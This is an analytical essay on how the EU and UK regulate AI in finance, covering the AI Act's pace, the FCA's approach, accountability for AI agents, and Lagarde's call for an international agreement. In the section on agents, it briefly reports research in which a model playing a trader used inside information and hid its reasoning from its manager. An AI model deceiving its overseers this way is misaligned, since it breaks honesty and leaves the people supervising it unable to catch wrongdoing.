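| The AI Act | 40 months | 50 times | 1,000 times |
| UK law on "buy now, pay later" credit | About 6 years | 1,200 times | 260,000 times |

Legislation is slow outside the EU too. The Parliament and the Council can act quickly when they agree, although in 2026 they did so mainly to postpone duties. The figure of 50 is probably closer to what happened with the AI Act, because most of the 40 months fell before 2024. The figure of 1,000 is a better guide to a similar law proposed by the Commission today, if progress continues at its current pace.

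METR's measure leaves out most of what a financial supervisor needs to know. It uses a 50% success rate, which a bank would not accept for its payments, and models are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. Skill at software also differs from skill at lending. Most importantly, the risk depends on how much authority firms give AI. The Brussels Times reported that in a 2026 survey cited by Lagarde, only 5% of asset managers had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

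Cyberattacks are the main exception. Better models become dangerous almost immediately because attackers can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, and they don't need a risk committee's approval.

Fast-changing technology doesn't make every rule obsolete. A rule becomes outdated quickly when it names something that changes, such as the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, though the Commission can adjust that number without a new law. The ban on market manipulation becomes outdated much more slowly because it describes a harm. The AI Act contains both kinds of rule. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate regime for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and the Parliament and the Council had to add such a regime during the negotiations. The entry on credit scoring did not have to be changed for this reason, since it describes a use of AI and not a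 type of model.

If a law is worded broadly, however, someone still has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means for a particular system, and firms may wait years for the answer. The slowest part of regulation may therefore come after the law has passed. The EU postponed the high-risk duties largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

### Broad rules and closer contact with firms

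In June, Rathi said the FCA would still need detailed rules in some areas, while in others "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore". This position is less absolute than his line about legislation never keeping up suggests. The remarks that Sofokleousin printed in July included his criticism of traditional rule-making but not his point that some areas still need detailed rules.

Rathi wanted the FCA to do more of what he called stewardship, which means helping firms and markets through technological change as well as checking on them. The FCA already provides data and computing power that firms can use to test AI systems. Rathi also expected to use the FCA's market-wide competition powers regularly, not just in exceptional cases, and offered to help banks share information about attacks without breaking competition law. He cited "buy now, pay later" as an example of acting before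 a law arrives. The product took about six years to come under the FCA's authority, but the FCA intervened before then.

He also wants the regulator itself to work faster. The FCA handles a billion rows of market data a day and is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to spot suspicious trading. In October, Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported that the FCA planned to automate more of its supervision and intervene more quickly. That month Rathi said the pace of AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *Risks put on ‘steroids’ by unprecedented pace of tech and AI development* (2026).

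The FCA can do much of this because Parliament has already given it wide powers, including to write rules for the firms it regulates. It relies heavily on two existing sets of rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to work toward good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named people responsible for parts of a firm. Ashley Alder, who chairs the FCA, said in July that this approach had been critical to keeping pace.

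EU supervisors have less freedom. The European authorities for banking and markets can draft detailed standards, but the Commission has to adopt them. The ECB can still take a similar approach to some extent. In its July letter to banks, for example, it used existing law, set a deadline and left each bank to work out the details.

The main danger of flexible regulation is that regulators wait instead of acting. In December 2025, Rathi said the FCA would make no AI-specific rules and would step in only for "egregious failures that are not dealt with", according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. A month later, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that wait-and-see regulation exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA for practical guidance on how consumer protection and personal accountability apply to AI, as Linklaters'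 *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains. Rathi's approach suits a chatbot that gives bad answers, because the firm can correct it and compensate customers. It is less suitable for a market crash, which can be over before anyone knows whether the firms have dealt with the cause.

The FCA's powers are also limited to the firms and activities it regulates. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, found that around 26% of consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Few of them know they would have no formal route to compensation. *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Mills, an FCA executive director, wanted Britain to consider whether to regulate such models. The FCA was to review the boundary of its powers within three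 to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

Mills is fairly sympathetic to Rathi's method. He drew on 140 written submissions, found the framework sound and saw no reason to rush to write rules, even though developers had released more than 20 frontier models since he started work in late 2025. Yet he concluded that supervising one firm at a time was no longer enough, because a change in one widely used model could affect many firms at once. Closer contact with each firm doesn't solve that problem by itself.

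### New rules for agents

Breeden went further than Rathi, saying that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed". She doubted that people could approve everything an agent does.

A rough calculation supports her. Suppose a bank's agents take 20,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people. If one action in a thousand is wrong, each person would see about one error a day among nearly a thousand correct actions, and would probably start approving them without looking.

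An AI model can mislead even a careful reviewer. In research that Lagarde cited in October, a model playing a trader acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager, so a manager who read only the model's explanation would have approved the trade.

Mills describes what could replace human approval of each AI action. In his scheme, a person can operate AI as a tool, collaborate with it, take its advice or authorise actions it has prepared. At the last stage, the person only observes while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits. Rules for that stage would have to cover the limits, the records an agent keeps, the power to stop it and who pays for mistakes.

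Payments show why the last question is difficult. Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a holiday for up to €2,000, and it buys non-refundable flights for the wrong week. Under EU payments law, a bank generally has to refund a payment its customer did not authorise. This customer authorised the agent but not those flights. The loss could reasonably fall on the customer, the bank, the airline or the agent's developer. Breeden expected the biggest issues in agentic payments to be how users consent to many transactions, how to settle disputes, and how to stop AI firms and payment systems from building incompatible networks.

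In the UK, the Treasury planned a consultation on adapting payments regulation to agents, and the Bank of England and the FCA were discussing accountability with industry and academics. In the EU, supervisors could explain how current law applies, but the Commission would have to propose any change to it. Bailey did not want to wait for that kind of process. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported his call on 30 September. A kill switch could come sooner than a full set of rules, but it has the same practical problems as a market-wide trading halt.

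Rules for agents are the most likely to go out of date. A law that lists permitted tools or requires a confirmation screen describes the agents of 2026, and developers may be building different ones by the time it applies. A rule that makes a named manager responsible would last longer. But Mills warned that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms rely on outside providers, and a manager can't do much about a model that a supplier updates overnight. No firm told him that the Senior Managers Regime should change, though many were considering how to comply with it as they automated more.

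The choice of who bears losses also affects whether anyone uses agents. Banks may block agents that serve customers well if they have to cover every loss, and only careless customers will let an agent spend their money if they have to bear every loss themselves.

### Lagarde's case for an international agreement

In a March lecture at Johns Hopkins University, Lagarde argued that even rivals should maintain a minimum of cooperation, for example on AI safety standards, according to Decode39's *From risk to uncertainty*. In June, she made her comparison with nuclear non-proliferation and called for an international framework.

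Lagarde gave a fuller argument on 1 October in *Where AI risks meet* (ECB, 2026), a speech at an ESRB conference in Frankfurt. According to *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı* ("AI warning from ECB President Christine Lagarde"), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, she saw dangers in financial markets, cyber resilience and geopolitics. She wanted policymakers to anticipate risks to the whole system, because AI was testing regulators' ability to follow risks that build up across many institutions.

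These dangers can reinforce one another. If many European banks used the same American model to look for flaws in their software and to help run their trading, and the US restricted its export, the banks would lose its help with both security and trading on the same day. The June restrictions were a mild version of this. Europe regained access to one model after some weeks, but access to the other remained limited to organisations the US administration had vetted.

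The October speech also contains Lagarde's clearest reported view of the AI Act. She called it an important step that sets rules according to risk, and said that ever more powerful frontier models would require global cooperation. Her complaint is about the reach of EU law much more than its speed. The EU can fine a developer that sells models in Europe, but it can't make the US government keep exporting them. A criminal in another country can also attack a European bank with a model whose developer has never done business in the EU.

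Her precedent was the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own nuclear arsenals and worked to stop the weapons from spreading while still competing with each other. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, five kept theirs and promised to pursue disarmament, and all could use nuclear energy for civilian purposes. International inspectors check civilian nuclear material in the countries that promised not to acquire weapons.

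An AI non-proliferation treaty might have the United States and China keep the most dangerous capabilities away from criminals while other countries got access to them for defence. That access would matter a great deal to Europe, which builds few frontier models. Without it, the treaty would leave Europe's banks dependent on other people's decisions.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on enforcement. Enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can find, but a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. The data centres used to train the largest models are easier to find, so limits on training look more practical than limits on possession. Even limits on training would achieve little without China, whose developers matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests within four months. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models also have everyday uses, and a bank can find flaws in its own systems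 with the same model an attacker would use.

A treaty would probably be slow too. The UN General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1970. That took more than twice as long as the AI Act.

Lagarde can't start the process herself, because the ECB has no power to negotiate a treaty on AI. The Commission would normally negotiate for the EU once the Council had authorised it, but national security remains largely a matter for the member states. The United States would also have to agree to restrain an industry it leads. Lagarde said it would be short-sighted for Washington to see an agreement only as a brake, since both sides have an interest in protecting critical systems. Her argument is probably strongest for cyberattacks, because American and European banks use much of the same software.

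Other supporters of an agreement focus on the rivalry between the US and China. Wolf (2026), in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, argued that a technological disarmament pact between the two countries would make everyone feel more secure. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thought a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. This is more realistic than waiting for good relations, but each side would still need to see what the other is doing to enforce the brakes.

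### What the FSB and the G7 can do

International financial bodies are already doing less ambitious work. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies, including China. On 10 June 2026 it opened a consultation on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI. The FSB has no legal power to impose these practices, so they will bind a firm only if its own authorities adopt them. They are also aimed at those who adopt AI, so they are more relevant to careless use of a model by a bank than to deliberate misuse by a criminal.

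A week later, on the day of Lagarde's Venice speech, G7 leaders agreed on a mandate at their summit in Évian. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance, and the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify best practices "as appropriate". The mandate sets no deadline and creates no rules, and China is not a G7 member. Better information sharing could still help banks soon, well before any treaty.

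Bailey, who chairs the FSB and runs the Bank of England, warned the G20 at the end of August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

Bank capital rules offer a closer precedent than nuclear weapons. Supervisors on the Basel Committee agree on common standards, which have no legal force until each country writes them into its own law. This avoids a treaty but is not especially fast. The committee completed its post-2008 reforms in December 2017, and the EU began to apply most of the last part in January 2025. The FSB could probably agree much sooner on what banks should report about their AI models than on limits to what those models may do.

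### The case that Europe regulates too much

In December 2025, well before Sintra, Rathi said the EU had moved too early with the AI Act and that premature rules on a fast-changing technology could become outdated, according to *UK financial watchdog to hold off on AI rules, Rathi says* (Gerace, 2025).

The most persuasive version of the argument concerns financial stability as well as growth. Lawmakers who write detailed rules before they know how people will use a technology have to guess, and companies then spend money complying with those guesses. Large American firms can afford this more easily than European start-ups, some of which will move abroad or never launch. European banks then buy even more of their AI from the United States. If that is right, strict EU rules deepen the dependence that Lagarde warned about in October and slow the banks that need AI to defend themselves.

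Rathi's evidence for the claim is mixed. According to Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025), he saw the EU's pause of parts of the AI Act as a sign of what happens to detailed rules when the frontier moves "every three to six months". The pause was still a Commission proposal when he spoke. It was proposed because standards were late, which suggests that the EU's timetable was unrealistic but doesn't show that the duties themselves were out of date. The rules for general-purpose models are better evidence for his claim, because lawmakers had to add them halfway through the legislative process.

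Critics also object to complexity. ECO News' *ECB Sintra forum puts AI and growth at centre stage* summarised a paper from the forum's programme on the costs and benefits of complex financial regulation. The paper found that regulation since the financial crisis had become more effective because it was more complex, but that complexity without enough rigour could hurt banks without making the financial system more stable.

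Bank capital rules show why length is a poor test of an AI rule. If every loan required the same capital, a bank would have a reason to prefer risky borrowers, who pay more interest. Sorting loans by risk removes much of that incentive but makes the rulebook longer. If the extra capital for risky loans is too small to change what the bank does, the bank pays for the sorting with almost no gain in safety. Similarly, a duty to write documents that no supervisor reads would fail the paper's test, but a demanding exercise in restoring a bank's systems might well pass it.

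Lagarde agrees with the critics that Europe has a serious investment problem, but unlike them, she attributes it to difficulty in turning knowledge into companies that can grow. In August she told business leaders in Geneva that Europe had largely missed the first digital revolution and must not do the same with AI. Vasques and Bertuzzi reported in *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* that the EU has about 6% of the world's population but as many as 15% of its researchers, and produces almost a fifth of the most-cited scientific publications. Euro area firms expected to put around 9% of their investment into AI in 2026.

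She blamed fragmented law and finance. A company that expands across the EU faces a different legal system in each country, and European firms depend heavily on bank loans because capital markets remain mostly national. In a Sintra paper, Bart van Ark found that more than 80% of the gap in productivity growth with the United States came from weaker performance within European industries, and that the digital sector accounted for over a third of the gap. These figures are good evidence of the size of the problem, but they do not separate the effect of the AI Act from that of small capital markets or 27 national company laws.

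Lagarde wants fewer barriers in the single market, though not necessarily fewer EU rules. She supports EU Inc., a proposed EU law that would give companies an optional legal form valid in every member state, so that a start-up could deal with one system instead of 27. She also supports the Savings and Investments Union, a plan to connect national capital markets. Legislators hoped to finish both by the end of 2026, but member states were still divided over how far to centralise supervision.

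### The reply that a crisis costs more

Lagarde answers those who fear the cost of regulation by arguing that financial crises have destroyed more jobs and savings than technology ever has. The strength of this argument depends on how much a given rule reduces the chance of a crisis.

If a crisis would cost an economy the size of the euro area €1.5 trillion, roughly a tenth of a year's output, a rule that lowers the yearly chance of such a crisis by 0.1 percentage points is worth €1.5 billion a year. That is well above the cost if compliance takes €500 million a year. If compliance costs €5 billion a year, the rule has to lower the chance by at least a third of a percentage point to justify the expense, unless it brings other benefits. Nobody can estimate such small changes reliably, so supporters and opponents of a rule can each choose numbers that suit them.

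The two sides often have different laws in mind. Critics of early regulation mostly object to the AI Act, whose high-risk duties protect borrowers and job applicants but have little effect on the chance of a crisis. Those duties need to be defended on grounds of fairness to individuals. The cost of a crisis is a much better argument for capital buffers, limits on funds' leverage and exercises in recovering from cyberattacks, none of which depends on predicting what the next model can do.

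The argument against waiting is stronger in some areas than in others. If a bank's scoring system treats nurses unfairly for a year, the bank can reassess them and pay compensation. But a supervisor who waits for proof that hedge funds have borrowed too much, or that banks can't restore their payment systems, may get it only during a crisis.

In Venice, Lagarde called for both a European capital markets union and careful oversight. Larger cross-border markets would let investors in many countries share a loss, which helps when the loss is moderate. They would also give an AI crash more ways to spread across borders, and each national supervisor would see only part of it. That makes the dispute over central supervision more urgent, since it would be easier to settle before the markets grow.
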